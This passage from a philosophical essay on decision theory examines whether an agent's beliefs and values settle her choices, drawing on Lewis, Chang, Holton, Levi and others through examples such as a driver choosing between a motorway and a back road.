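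This reasoning assumes that the agent can say what the new life would be worth to her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of the most important choices she cannot. Paul imagines someone with one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and say they love it, but also that no human could understand what it is like. Paul's main real example is having a first child. A parent can learn what it is like to have that child only by having it, and doing so may also change what she cares about most. She cannot work out the expected utility beforehand because she lacks the experience needed to assign the utilities. And if her values are going to change, it is unclear whether she should decide by her present values or her future ones.

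One reply to the first difficulty is that she can ask other parents, or look at surveys of how satisfied they are, and so form a credence about how much she would like being a parent even if she cannot imagine it. This does not help with the second difficulty. Suppose that she now values a childless life at 60 and life as a parent at 40, but would come to value life as a parent at 90 if she had a child. By her present values she should not have a child. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that she take a weighted average of the utilities of her different selves. Suppose also that she would still value a childless life at 60 later on, so that its average is 60 whatever the weights. Having a child then scores 65 if she gives her present and future selves equal weight, but only 55 if she gives her future self a weight of 0.3. The best act therefore depends on the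 weights, even if the two selves' utilities are comparable, which is doubtful. One could count the weights among her present values, as a measure of how much she cares about what her future self will want. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like, which also makes the problem one about a present desire.

Less dramatic changes raise a different question about where utilities come from. Philip Pettit argued in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991) that people desire options because of the properties they think the options have, and that they deliberate about these properties. The driver, for example, considers that the back road is reliable and pretty, and that its last stretch is badly lit. If Pettit is right, a table of utilities leaves out much of the deliberation, because she has to think about these properties before she can assign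 the back road a utility of 60.

It also makes some changes hard to classify. Suppose the driver remembers the beech woods along the back road and starts to prefer that route. She has always known about the woods and liked them, so she seems to have acquired neither new evidence nor a new ultimate value. An ideal agent would already have taken the woods into account. A bounded agent can come to value an option differently when she thinks of a property she already knew about, much as a chess player's beliefs change when she spots a winning move. The driver's preference changed without her choosing it, which gives some support to the psychological reading of the claim. But a theory that says deliberation consists of updating must then cover changes of attention as well as responses to evidence.

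### Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

If ultimate values were themselves beliefs, most obviously beliefs about what is good, Bayes' rule could govern them too. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996), David Lewis argued that decision theory conflicts with the thesis that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it would be good. The thesis measures desirability from 0 to 1, like credence, so someone who is 80 per cent confident that a new bypass would be good for her town would desire it to degree 0.8.

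Let A be "the council will build the bypass" and G be "it would be good if the council built it". According to the thesis, V(A) = Cr(G). Lewis's simplest argument, as Bradley and Stefánsson reconstruct it, needs one more premise, which they call Invariance: learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. By Invariance, V(A) stays the same when the agent learns A. The thesis must still hold after she learns A, so Cr(G) must also stay the same. This means that Cr(G | A) = Cr(G), so her credence that the bypass would be good is independent of whether the council will build it.

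This equality is easy to upset. Suppose that she begins with these credences:

| | G: it would be good | Not G |
|---|---|---|
| A: the council will build it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Not A | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Cr(G) and Cr(G | A) are both one half, as the thesis requires. A planner whom she trusts now tells her that if the council does not build the bypass, it will be passing up something good. This rules out only the bottom right-hand cell, so by Bayes' rule each of the other three rises to one third. Cr(G) rises to two thirds, but Cr(G | A) is still one half, because the two cells in the top row are still equal. She cannot satisfy the thesis, Invariance and Bayes' rule both before and after this conversation. Lewis gave up the thesis. Hájek and Pettit add that requiring only that desire and belief be nearly equal would not help, because the gap can be large.

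Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the premise to give up is Invariance, which conflicts with the theory of desirability that Lewis himself was using. On that theory V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. News that is certain to be true makes no difference to anyone, so let its value be 0. By Jeffrey's formula,

0 = Cr(A) × V(A) + Cr(not A) × V(not A).

As the agent becomes surer of A, Cr(not A) and the second term both approach 0, so V(A) must too. For example, someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day would not be excited to hear that she will, although she would be appalled to hear that she won't. Nor would anyone pay to bring about something she knew had already happened. The philosopher Douglas Campbell also concludes that Lewis's argument is unsound, because it rests on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

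Saving the thesis in this way has a drawback. If the agent's desire for the bypass fades as she becomes sure of getting it, and that desire equals her belief that it is good, then the belief has to fade too. Anyone who thinks goodness is an objective fact will find that hard to accept. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers change, because the scale measures value from a zero point that depends on what the agent expects. Her ranking of possible worlds from better to worse can stay the same.

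They think the simple thesis is false anyway, for a reason unrelated to updating. Suppose that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat and are drowning. One can be practically certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both would be about twice as desirable. But if desire equals credence, one's credence that saving both would be good would have to be nearly 2, and no credence can exceed 1. With six friends in the water, and each rescue counting equally, one's credence that saving any particular friend would be good could be no higher than one sixth. This decisively refutes the simple thesis, which equates how sure someone is that a thing is good with how good she thinks it is.

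In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) had already proposed a version that avoids this confusion. In his version, a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness, which is the average of the degrees of goodness it might have, weighted by her credence in each. Broome holds that this is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent, provided that the content of a claim like "the bypass would be good to degree 5" is not fixed.

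Hájek and Pettit respond similarly, to defend a form of the original thesis. Lewis assumes that G is the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. But if "the bypass would be good" means roughly "I approve of the bypass", its meaning depends on the speaker's state of mind and can shift whenever her credences do. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because one can always find some proposition in which the agent's credence matches her desire, but there would be no reason to regard it as the proposition that the thing is objectively good. Another worry is that when one person calls the bypass good and another denies it, each is only reporting an attitude, so they do not really disagree. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who expect to have similar attitudes can treat a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. This may rescue the equation,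 but it does little to reduce values to beliefs. If "good" means "I approve of it", an agent who believes that something is good believes that she approves of it, and her belief is true only if she already does.

Others have tried to avoid Lewis's argument by using causal decision theory. In *Counterfactual desire as belief*, Williams (2010) finds that versions of the argument still arise under most formulations of that theory, and he rejects the one formulation that blocks them.

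Broome's version is the most useful of these proposals for people who are unsure what matters. Someone who wonders how much the suffering of fish matters can have credences about it and revise them when she hears a good argument. To that extent, Bayes' rule applies to values. But the degrees of goodness in Broome's average now play the role that utilities did before. As Bradley and Stefánsson stress, all these theses are about how a rational agent's desires should correspond to her beliefs, and even a perfect correspondence wouldn't make desire and belief the same attitude.

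### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, attempts a more thorough reduction. Its supporters describe perception and action as two ways of making an agent's expectations match what happens. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a creature that strongly expects its body temperature to be 37°C. Cold surprises the creature, and it can remove the surprise by putting on a coat. Its goal takes the form of a prediction that it works to make true.

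To write the driver's goals in this way, give each outcome o a *goal probability*

g(o) = exp(u(o)) ÷ Z,

where u(o) is its utility and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If p(o) is the probability of outcome o when she takes a given option, the option's *divergence* from her goals is

D = the sum over all outcomes of p(o) × ln(p(o) ÷ g(o)).

D is 0 if the option would produce outcomes with exactly the goal probabilities, and it is larger the worse the match. Substituting the formula for g and rearranging gives

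−D = expected utility + entropy − ln Z.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is 0 if the outcome is certain and about 0.69 for a fair coin. Since ln Z is the same for every option, the option with the smallest divergence has the highest sum of expected utility and entropy. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) calls the entropy term an exploration bonus because it favours options that keep many final states open.

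The bonus can change what the driver should do. Suppose we divide her utilities by ten, so that a clear motorway is worth 10, a jammed one 0 and the back road 6. Suppose also that her credence in a jam is 0.42.

| | Expected utility | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 5.8 | 0.68 | 6.48 |
| Back road | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Expected utility favours the back road, while the divergence score favours the motorway. In ordinary decision theory, dividing all the utilities by ten makes no difference to any choice, but here it does. On the original scale, the motorway scores 58.68 and the back road scores 60, so the driver should take the back road. Anyone who uses this score therefore has to decide how to weigh a unit of utility against a unit of entropy, and the driver's ordinary preferences do not determine that.

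The result also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. The table gives the back road a single outcome, but suppose one divides it into "back road while the motorway is clear" and "back road while the motorway is jammed". The driver does not care about the difference, so each has a utility of 6. The expected utility of the back road is still 6, but it now has an entropy of 0.68 as well, which raises its score to 6.68 and makes it the best option. It is hard to believe that what she ought to do depends on a distinction she does not care about.

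Levine's version of active inference, which is easier to defend, replaces the entropy of outcomes with the information that the agent expects to gain. The driver will find out whether there is a jam if she takes the motorway but not if she takes the back road, so the scores are again 6.48 and 6. They would change if a sign on the back road displayed the motorway traffic, but that is at least the kind of fact that could reasonably affect her choice. An agent that maximises expected utility seeks information only when it expects to use it, and it may have to plan far ahead to discover that it will. Levine explains that rewarding information directly can replace this planning and takes less computation. The drawback is that the driver may risk a jam to learn something she will never need to know.

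Without the bonus, the reduction is exact and changes nothing. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) shows that an option's expected utility equals the expected logarithm of the goal probability plus a constant, so maximising one always maximises the other. It also shows that preferences can be divided between probabilities and utilities in other ways without changing any choice, which makes it harder to infer the two from behaviour. But writing utilities as probabilities does not make them beliefs about what will happen.

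The driver thinks there is a 42 per cent chance of a jam on the motorway, but her goal probability for a clear run there is about 98 per cent. She would be incoherent if she believed both figures, but the goal probabilities describe how much she wants each outcome, not what she expects if she takes the motorway. Evidence should change only her expectations. If it also changed her goal probabilities, a spell of bad traffic would make her want jams. Levine describes an extreme case, in which an agent has no separate goals and tries to minimise surprise relative to its own predictions. It would look for the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark, quiet room.

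The reduction does let an agent use the same approximate methods to work out where it is and what to do, which matters if exact methods are too slow. But mixing the two tasks risks biasing the agent's beliefs. In the model of Friston and colleagues, when the evidence about the agent's situation is ambiguous, its beliefs lean towards whatever would suit its preferred plan. They present this as an explanation of why people are often optimistic. A driver with this bias would underestimate the chance of a jam because she hoped to take the motorway.

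*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with *control as inference*, a machine-learning method that keeps goals out of the agent's model of the world. The agent supposes that it will act optimally and infers from this what it will do. But if the driver supposed that her trip on the motorway had gone optimally, and applied Bayes' rule with the utilities above, she would become more than 99.99 per cent sure that the road was clear. Programmers usually prevent such wishful thinking by fixing the agent's beliefs about how the world responds to its acts, so that the supposition can change only its view of what it will do.

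## When beliefs and values do not settle the choice

Suppose the driver will hear no more traffic news, and her credence in a jam is exactly 0.4. Both roads are then worth 60 to her, and the decision rule returns both as best. She can take only one, so something else has to select it.

### Ties

The traditional illustration is Buridan's ass, a hungry animal that stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The story is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, but the theologian al-Ghazali had already described a man choosing between two equally tempting dates. Al-Ghazali concluded that people must have a capacity for telling apart things that are alike. According to decision theory, the ass should walk to one of the bales, since standing still is worse, but the theory gives it no reason to pick one bale over the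 other.

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection *picking*, in contrast to *choosing*, which means selecting something for a reason. *Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1985) gives the example of someone who may take one sweet from a bowl of sweets that look identical to her. She would rather have a sweet than none, but she has no reason to prefer any particular one. Leibniz had written that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", which is true in Ullmann-Margalit's sense of the word.

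People often pick when little is at stake, for example from a row of soup cans in a supermarket. But someone who must cut one of two wires to stop a bomb, and has no idea which is right, also has to pick. Tossing a coin would only postpone this, because she would first have to pick which wire heads stood for.

A machine could break ties by always taking the first option on its list, and people probably have similar habits, such as when a shopper reaches for the nearest can. A habit like this need not be a belief or a value. The shopper doesn't think the nearest can is better than the others. If she took it to save effort, she preferred it, so there was no tie to break.

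Exact ties are rare, though, and easily broken. If the driver's credence in a jam rises to 0.41, the motorway is worth 59 and the back road is the better choice. If all hard decisions were ties, a trivial advantage for either option would settle them.

### Options the agent cannot rank

A trivial advantage in one option often does not settle a choice. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, illustrates the *small-improvement argument* with a diner who is offered lemon sorbet or apple pie and cares only about which tastes better to her.

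1. To the diner, the pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better than the pie without it.
3. The pie with whipped cream does not taste better than the sorbet.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet. The pie with cream is better than the pie but not better than the sorbet, so they are not equally good.
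5. The pie is therefore neither better than the sorbet, nor worse than it, nor equally good.

No single set of utilities fits these judgements, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other. In 1954 Savage used the same kind of improvement to test whether someone was indifferent between two things or preferred one. Twenty years later the philosopher Ronald de Sousa used it to argue that some options have no ranking relative to each other.

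Chang denies that one dessert is better and the diner just can't tell which. She argues that people have authority over how things taste to them, and that if the cream makes too small a difference to notice, one can add more. She also thinks people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither of two options is better, much as they can be sure enough of having turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. Her arguments are convincing for desserts but less so for a choice between careers in law and philosophy, the sort of case she most wants to explain, because nobody knows how twenty years in either would go. A higher starting salary in law might fail to settle that choice only because it is small compared with everything the person is unsure about.

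Decision theory can accommodate the diner by using more than one set of utilities for her, so that she prefers one dessert to another only when every set ranks it higher.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Sorbet | 10 | 6 |
| Plain pie | 6 | 10 |
| Pie with cream | 7 | 11 |

Both sets rank the pie with cream above the plain pie, but they differ on whether the sorbet is better than either pie. This gives exactly the judgements in the argument. If all three desserts are on the menu, the plain pie is not best on either set, so her values rule it out but allow the sorbet or the pie with cream.

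Chang objects to treating such cases as indeterminate, because an arbitrary selection would then always be rational and nothing would explain why the choice is hard. She thinks the sorbet and the pie are *on a par*, meaning that they differ in value but neither is better. This can happen when two things have very different qualities but similar overall value, like an original but badly developed essay and a solid but derivative one that both earn a B. The sorbet and the pie are still comparable, since a thimbleful of sorbet would be worse than a large slice of pie.

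According to Chang, a person whose options are on a par can *commit* to one of them. Someone choosing between law and philosophy may commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. This commitment gives her a new reason to become a philosopher, which may make that the best option for her. Another person with the same reasons might commit to the financial security of law. A third might *drift* into law because it is the easiest path or would please her parents. Chang does not think drifting is irrational.

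Chang's earlier paper *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009) offers two considerations in favour of such reasons. First, it can seem rational to keep deliberating after becoming practically certain that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, and people sometimes then conclude that one is better without thinking they were wrong before. Second, rational people differ strikingly in which careers they have most reason to pursue.

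Anyone who thinks that decisions depend only on beliefs and values will want to describe the future philosopher's commitment as coming to value intellectual excitement more. Chang rejects this, and holds that commitments cannot be explained in terms of belief, desire or even intention. Even if the commitment is a change of value, it differs from that of the walker who came to love wild places after a month in the mountains, because the philosopher makes the change directly, by an act of will. It is also unclear why she commits to excitement rather than security. If her earlier reasons favour neither, her commitment looks rather like picking, though with large consequences.

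Ullmann-Margalit suspected that picking might underlie who we fundamentally are. In *Opting* she discusses irrevocable decisions that transform a person's beliefs and utilities, and gives Edward VIII's abdication as a possible example. After such a decision, people keep measuring their lives against the option they rejected, which they don't do after picking a can of soup. She had heard of some evidence that people make their biggest decisions more carelessly than ordinary ones, but did not know how conclusive it was.

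Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, observes that rational choice theory has no room for choices that are difficult in principle, because an agent who aims to maximise something can have difficulty only with the calculation. Tenenbaum, in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, argues that various theories of incommensurable options also fail to explain why some of these choices are hard. Chang attributes the difficulty to the will, since the person has to put herself behind one option. This fits the experience of choosing a career but not of choosing a dessert, since most diners who can't rank sorbet and pie simply order one.

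### Plans and intentions

The diner can leave herself worse off by reconsidering. Suppose she orders the pie with cream, swaps it for the sorbet, and then swaps the sorbet for the plain pie. Her values permit each swap, because she doesn't think the new dessert is worse than the one she gives up. But she ends up with the plain pie, which she likes less than the pie with cream. She could have avoided this by sticking to her first order.

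Bratman attributes inertia to intentions, meaning that people tend not to reconsider them without new information. In an example that Sinhababu quotes, Bratman's strongest desire is to go to Tanner library, but he is still seriously considering taking the afternoon off for a concert. If he *intended* to go to the library, he would stop considering the concert and start looking at bus timetables. Bratman concludes that intention is a different state from desire, since he can have the desire without treating the matter as settled. According to Carl Ginet's review of the philosopher Richard Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton agrees, and thinks that creatures with our cognitive limitations need stable intentions to coordinate with each other and with their own future selves.

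Sinhababu answers that a desire alone may not control conduct, but a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it does. On his account, someone intends a result if she desires it, believes that a certain behaviour in an expected situation would make it more likely, and would start that behaviour without further practical reasoning if she thought the situation had arrived. He measures the motivation to act by multiplying the strength of the desire by how much the behaviour would raise the chance of satisfying it. A basketball player can therefore intend to score from beyond the halfway line even though she expects to miss.

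Sinhababu divides the inertia of intentions into two phenomena. First, people do not keep reopening settled questions. He thinks this needs little explanation, because they don't keep re-examining their beliefs either. Second, they avoid plans that conflict with those they already have, which he explains by their beliefs about what they will do. Suppose that at eight in the morning Mike has no wish to go to the library, but predicts that by noon he will intend to go and will be able to. Mike will not make other plans for noon because he does not expect to be in a position to carry them out, just as he will not plan to issue a papal bull. As for the bus timetables, Sinhababu points out that desires themselves draw attention to ways of satisfying them.

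Sinhababu's account explains particularly well why people abandon their intentions. Susie has decided to leave Robert, who steals her money to buy cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes will be, but when she sees him, she changes her mind without having learned anything new. On his account, seeing Robert strengthens her desire for him more than merely knowing what he looks like, while her desire to keep her money stays the same. A general disposition not to reconsider without new information does not explain why Susie's intention was so much less stable than other people's.

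The requirement that she would act *without further practical reasoning* creates a problem for using this account to defend the psychological reading. Sinhababu includes it to exclude people who have a suitable desire and belief but haven't yet put them together. Two people could therefore have the same desires and beliefs when only one has decided. The traveller who concluded on Monday that the bus was best, and decided on Tuesday to take it, may have put her desires and beliefs together on Tuesday without revising either. Sinhababu claims only to describe human intentions, and accepts that someone could build an artificial intelligence whose intentions do not consist of beliefs and desires.

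*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* brings plans into the theory in another way, by treating them as something the agent values. Once the driver has formed a plan, abandoning it has some negative value for her, so following it will usually maximise expected utility. Suppose she has picked the motorway and changing her plan has a value of −2. The motorway is still worth 60, but the back road is now worth only 58. If her credence in a jam rises from 0.4 to 0.41, the motorway is worth 59 and she keeps to it, but if it reaches 0.45, the motorway is worth 55 and she changes her mind. She can ignore any news that leaves her credence below 0.42, which saves her a good deal of thought. Habits can save thought in a similar way, as when people brush their teeth every morning without considering whether to.

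This policy is sensible, but it cannot explain how she picked the motorway, since her plan had no value before she made it. It is also unclear what the 2 measures. If plans matter to her only because they save thought, this one should stop mattering once she has thought the question through again, yet people often still feel drawn to their original plan. The textbook can call this attraction a value because it uses "desire" for whatever motivates a person. But that makes intentions desires by definition, and Bratman could accept this without changing his view of how intentions work.

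Intentions can be independent of what a person values only up to a point. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined someone who will receive a large reward on Tuesday if on Monday she intends to drink a toxin on Wednesday. She does not have to drink it, so if people could form intentions at will, she could easily get the reward. But she knows that by Wednesday she will have either received the reward or lost it, and will have no reason to drink. As Ginet reports, Holton thinks that someone who knows she would change her mind on Wednesday probably can't form the intention.

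### Holton's act of choice

Holton argues more ambitiously in *The Act of Choice* (2006) that beliefs and values are not sufficient. He argues that choosing is something people do, and that their prior beliefs and desires do not determine what they choose. Someone who is wondering what to do typically has to choose before she acts, and typically acts once she has chosen.

Philosophers often describe a decision as a sequence in which a person weighs her options, judges one best, forms an intention to do it, and acts. Holton (2009), in *Free Will V*, points out that this leaves choice with no useful role. If the intention follows automatically from the judgement, there is nothing to choose. If it does not, the extra step of choosing seems only to create an opportunity to go wrong.

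His solution is that people often never judge which option is best, because doing so is difficult and takes time. A person may have several options that look good and think the best is probably among them, but be unable to tell which it is before she has to act. Choice is the capacity to form an intention without having ranked the options. People can also use it when they do know what is best, which is partly why they can act against their own better judgement.

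Such a person cannot go by her own subjective ranking, because she lacks one. Taking any option she believes is good enough, as Simon's chess players do when they look for a clearly won position, would not help much either, because several options may meet that standard. Holton argues that treating choosing as an act does not lead to an infinite regress in which people must first choose to choose. People perform many acts, such as habitual ones, without choosing to, and he says they usually do not choose to make their choices.

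Holton thinks this kind of choice differs from picking, despite the resemblance, because people are often good at choosing without knowing how they do it. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein's work on firefighters, missile operators and nurses who care for newborns. A nurse may decide to call a doctor because she has unconsciously registered a pattern in a baby's skin colour. Her decision is not random, although she may be unable to tell this by introspection, whereas someone who picks knows that her selection is effectively random.

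Holton also believes that if people judge an option to be best at all, they often do so after choosing it. In experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people looked at a row of identical items and tended to judge the one furthest to the right the best. Holton finds it more plausible that they tended to choose the right-hand item, and inferred from their choice that it must be the best, than that they tended to judge it the best. He may be right, but the result does not show it, because either tendency would lead people to favour the right-hand item and praise it afterwards.

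Holton argues, in lecture notes also called *The Act of Choice*, that forming beliefs in this way can be reasonable. Suppose someone unconsciously picks up on a reliable sign of which of two options is better in 30 per cent of her decisions, and does no better than chance in the rest. If she always assumes that she chose the better option, she will be right 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 per cent of the time, even if she can never tell which kind of decision she has made. The method fails if irrelevant cues tend to lead her to the worse option, as they would if she favoured items on the right and shops put their worst goods there.

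If the nurse unconsciously believed that calling the doctor was best, then a belief would have determined her choice after all. Holton suspects that her disposition is too crude to be a belief, because it might lead her to call the doctor even if she knew that this particular baby's colouring was harmless. Judging something to be *best* also involves comparing it with the alternatives, and he doubts that her unconscious states can do this. He later softened his claim about timing. In *Free Will V* he thinks it more likely that an option appeals to someone, she imagines acting on it, this changes her judgement, and the new judgement makes the option more or less appealing.

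The philosopher Tillmann Vierkant doubts that Holton has separated choosing from picking. If an expert has no awareness of what draws her to one option, then as far as she can tell she might as well toss a coin, which would waste her expertise. But in one of Holton's own examples, a fireman at an apparently harmless fire has a strong sense that he must get out, and retreats minutes before the house collapses. He can't explain the feeling, but he is aware of it and follows it, rather than picking at random between options that seem equal to him. And if the feeling is enough to make him leave, a separate act of choice seems to have no role. Vierkant thinks the act of choice consists in managing one's own thinking, for example by concentrating on a question or refusing to reopen it.

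None of this conflicts with determinism, the thesis that earlier conditions and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Holton denies that beliefs and desires determine choices, but something else about the person might. In a passage that Information Philosopher quotes, he limits this denial to psychological states "to which we have access", since experience is no guide to the others. Libertarians, who believe that free will requires some undetermined choices, appeal to similar cases. *Why there are no good arguments for determinism* discusses *torn decisions*, in which someone has no conscious belief about which option is best and decides without resolving the conflict. The version of libertarianism it describes requires some of these decisions to be undetermined, but the experience of making one can't establish that it is. Ginet compares this experience to watching a balloon move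 and getting the impression that nothing is moving it, because one can see nothing that does.

### What is left of the three readings

The normative reading still holds if it is amended slightly to say that beliefs and values may determine a set of permissible acts instead of a single best one. The driver and the diner can each take any of their permissible options without making a mistake. Chang's theory would require a larger change, because she holds that a commitment can make an option best when it was not best before. If commitments count as values, an agent's beliefs and values still determine her best act once she has committed herself. But they do so partly because of a decision she has already made, whereas the normative reading was meant to specify what she should decide.

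Such cases are a bigger problem for the modelling reading. An observer who knew all the credences and utilities of a thousand drivers with a credence of 0.4 in a jam could not predict which road any of them would take. Her predictions would improve if she asked the drivers which road they had planned to take, or learned that most of them usually turn right when they are indifferent. She could add these plans and habits to her model as extra values, but she would have to discover them first, and the drivers' utilities for the two journeys would not help her do that.

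Ties are a clear counterexample to the psychological reading. An ideal agent may have considered all the evidence and know exactly what she wants, yet still have to choose between two equally good roads. A defender can reply that human desires are rarely so steady. Sinhababu describes Tanya, who wants vodka and tequila about equally and changes her mind several times on the way to the bar as small cues strengthen one desire or the other. If people always break ties this way, their picking is a change of value. But an agent with perfectly steady desires would still need a tie-breaker, even if only a habit of taking the first option listed.

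Holton's cases are much more common than exact ties, but they are weaker evidence against the psychological reading. The fireman's feeling is plausibly a sign that his credence in danger has risen, even though he cannot say why. A decision theorist could then explain his retreat entirely by his credences and his desire to live. He did not consciously judge that leaving was best, but credences and utilities need not be conscious. Holton would probably not accept this explanation, since he writes in his annotated *Bibliography* that he doubts people have credences at all, as philosophers standardly understand them.

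## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Suppose the driver has taken the motorway on nine of her last ten trips into the city. A passenger who knows this might reasonably be 90 per cent confident that she will take it today. Can the driver herself have a credence about this while she is still deciding?

If deciding consists of revising beliefs and values, it seems that a deliberating agent should be able to predict her own choice. On one natural version of this account, she begins unsure which option she will choose, and has decided once she is sure. This version requires *act credences*, an agent's probabilities for the options she is still deciding between. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have both argued that a deliberating agent should not have any. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

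In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the view that a deliberating agent cannot predict her own choice. On the weak version, she cannot already be certain that she will take a particular option, or that she won't. This is plausible, since there seems little point in deliberating about something already settled. On the strong version, she cannot assign any probabilities to her options, not even 0.9 or 0.5. Levi still allows her to predict what other people will do and what she will choose next week.

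The strong version also rules out credences about anything that the agent's choice would be evidence for. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* gives the example of a man who is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If his credence that she will worry is 0.3, his credence that he will go to Iraq must also be 0.3. So if he cannot have a credence about where he will go, he cannot have one about whether she will worry.

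### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn's simpler argument, from a 1977 paper, is that decisions never depend on act credences. Calculating an option's expected utility requires credences about the states, but not about which option the agent will choose. For the driver, the motorway has an expected utility of 70 and the back road 60, whether or not she expects to take the motorway. Her act credences therefore can't be inferred from her choice, and a theory of decisions is simpler without them.

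Rabinowicz replies that even if act credences are useless, that is no reason to give them up. Yesterday, on the evidence of ten trips, the driver was 90 per cent confident that she would take the motorway. Beginning to deliberate gives her no evidence against this, so Spohn would have to show that keeping the credence does some harm. Keeping it might even help, by saving her from thinking hard about an unattractive option that she is unlikely to take.

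Hájek adds a parallel from the philosopher Edward Elliott. Standard decision theory doesn't use utilities for states, but nobody concludes that people don't have them. The driver can hope that the motorway is clear even though she can do nothing about it. People also seem able to compare the probabilities of their own options. A diner still looking at the wine list can judge that he is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to order both than to order a shot of petrol.

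Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, says the purpose of credences is to work out expected utilities. He calls credences that an agent cannot use for this "a useless epiphenomenon", but he does not claim that act credences are incoherent. Hájek thinks the main purpose of credences is to represent uncertainty, and a deliberating agent is usually uncertain what she will do. If Hájek is right, Spohn's argument shows only that act credences do not usually affect which option is best.

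### Betting on one's own acts

Spohn's other argument starts from the practice of measuring credences by bets. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should pay up to 7 for a bet that pays 10 if it rains, and up to 70 for one that pays 100. The most she should pay is always the same fraction of the prize, and this fraction is her credence.

This fails when the bet is on her own act. Suppose someone offers the driver one of three bets that she will take the back road, with prices and prizes measured in units of her utility.

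| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Gain if she wins | Back road plus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 0.67 | 15 | 75 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | 65 |
| 90 | 105 | 0.86 | 15 | 75 |

The motorway is worth 70, so she should accept a bet if it would make the back road worth more than that. She should therefore accept the bets that cost 30 and 90 and refuse the one that costs 10. Because her willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the odds, no fraction could be her credence.

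Rabinowicz points out that this assumes she is sure to take the back road if she accepts the bet. If she might take the motorway out of habit, she could lose her 30 or 90, and the odds would matter again. But if she is sure because she is certain she will act rationally, she can predict her choice with certainty, which even the weak version forbids.

He finds a better argument along the same lines. If offering the driver a large enough gain makes her more likely to take the back road, then her response cannot measure how likely she was to take that road before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this, but concludes only that bets are a poor way to measure such credences. Hájek gives a good example of the same problem outside deliberation. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. Even so,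 he really was confident before anyone offered the bet.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could measure act credences in principle. The driver agrees to trade a bet on the back road at a fixed price, without knowing whether she will be the buyer or the seller. Suppose the bet pays 10 if she takes the back road, and its price is 6. If her credence that she will take the back road is c, buying is worth 10c − 6 to her and selling is worth 6 − 10c. One of these is negative unless c is 0.6, so if she wants to guard against the worse side, she should agree only if her credence is 0.6. The agreement gives her no incentive to take either road, because she doesn't know which one would win her money. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever so ignorant of which side they will have to take, so this method could measure few act credences.

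Levi's own betting argument treats the bet and the act as a single choice. Suppose the driver can buy a bet that pays 10 if she takes the motorway. At any price up to 10, buying the bet and taking the motorway is at least as good as taking the motorway without it. Her fair price is therefore 10, and if prices measure credences, she must be certain that she will take the motorway. By the weak version, the back road is then not one of her options. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision, leaving a decision rule nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi denies that she should have credences about her own acts.

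Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do each separately. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he is unsure whether he will change lanes. Similarly, the driver might not want to pay 10 for the bet if she has any doubt about which road she will take. Levi answers that she controls both the bet and the road, which rules out such doubt. If she considers the bet separately, she is treating her choice of road as outside her control and is no longer deliberating about it.

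This is a fair answer to Rabinowicz, but Hájek rejects other steps in the argument. Even if the driver is certain she will take the motorway, she is still able to take the back road. And an agent can be certain she will choose the best option without knowing which option that is, like a chess player looking for a winning move. An ideal agent would see the best option immediately, but then she would not need to deliberate.

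### Knowing what one will do by deciding

Another defence of Levi's view appeals to how people know their own minds. If someone asks the driver whether she believes it is raining, she looks at the sky rather than searching her mind for a belief. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because she looks through the question about her belief to a question about the weather. Richard Moran, who wrote an influential book about it in 2001, thinks the same is true of action. When someone asks herself what she is going to do, she normally answers by considering what to do.

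Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, base their version of Levi's thesis on this. They imagine a guest house owner asking a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. The guest would normally answer both questions by deciding whether to have toast, even though the second sounds like a request for a forecast. He can make an ordinary forecast about whether he will have toast tomorrow, though.

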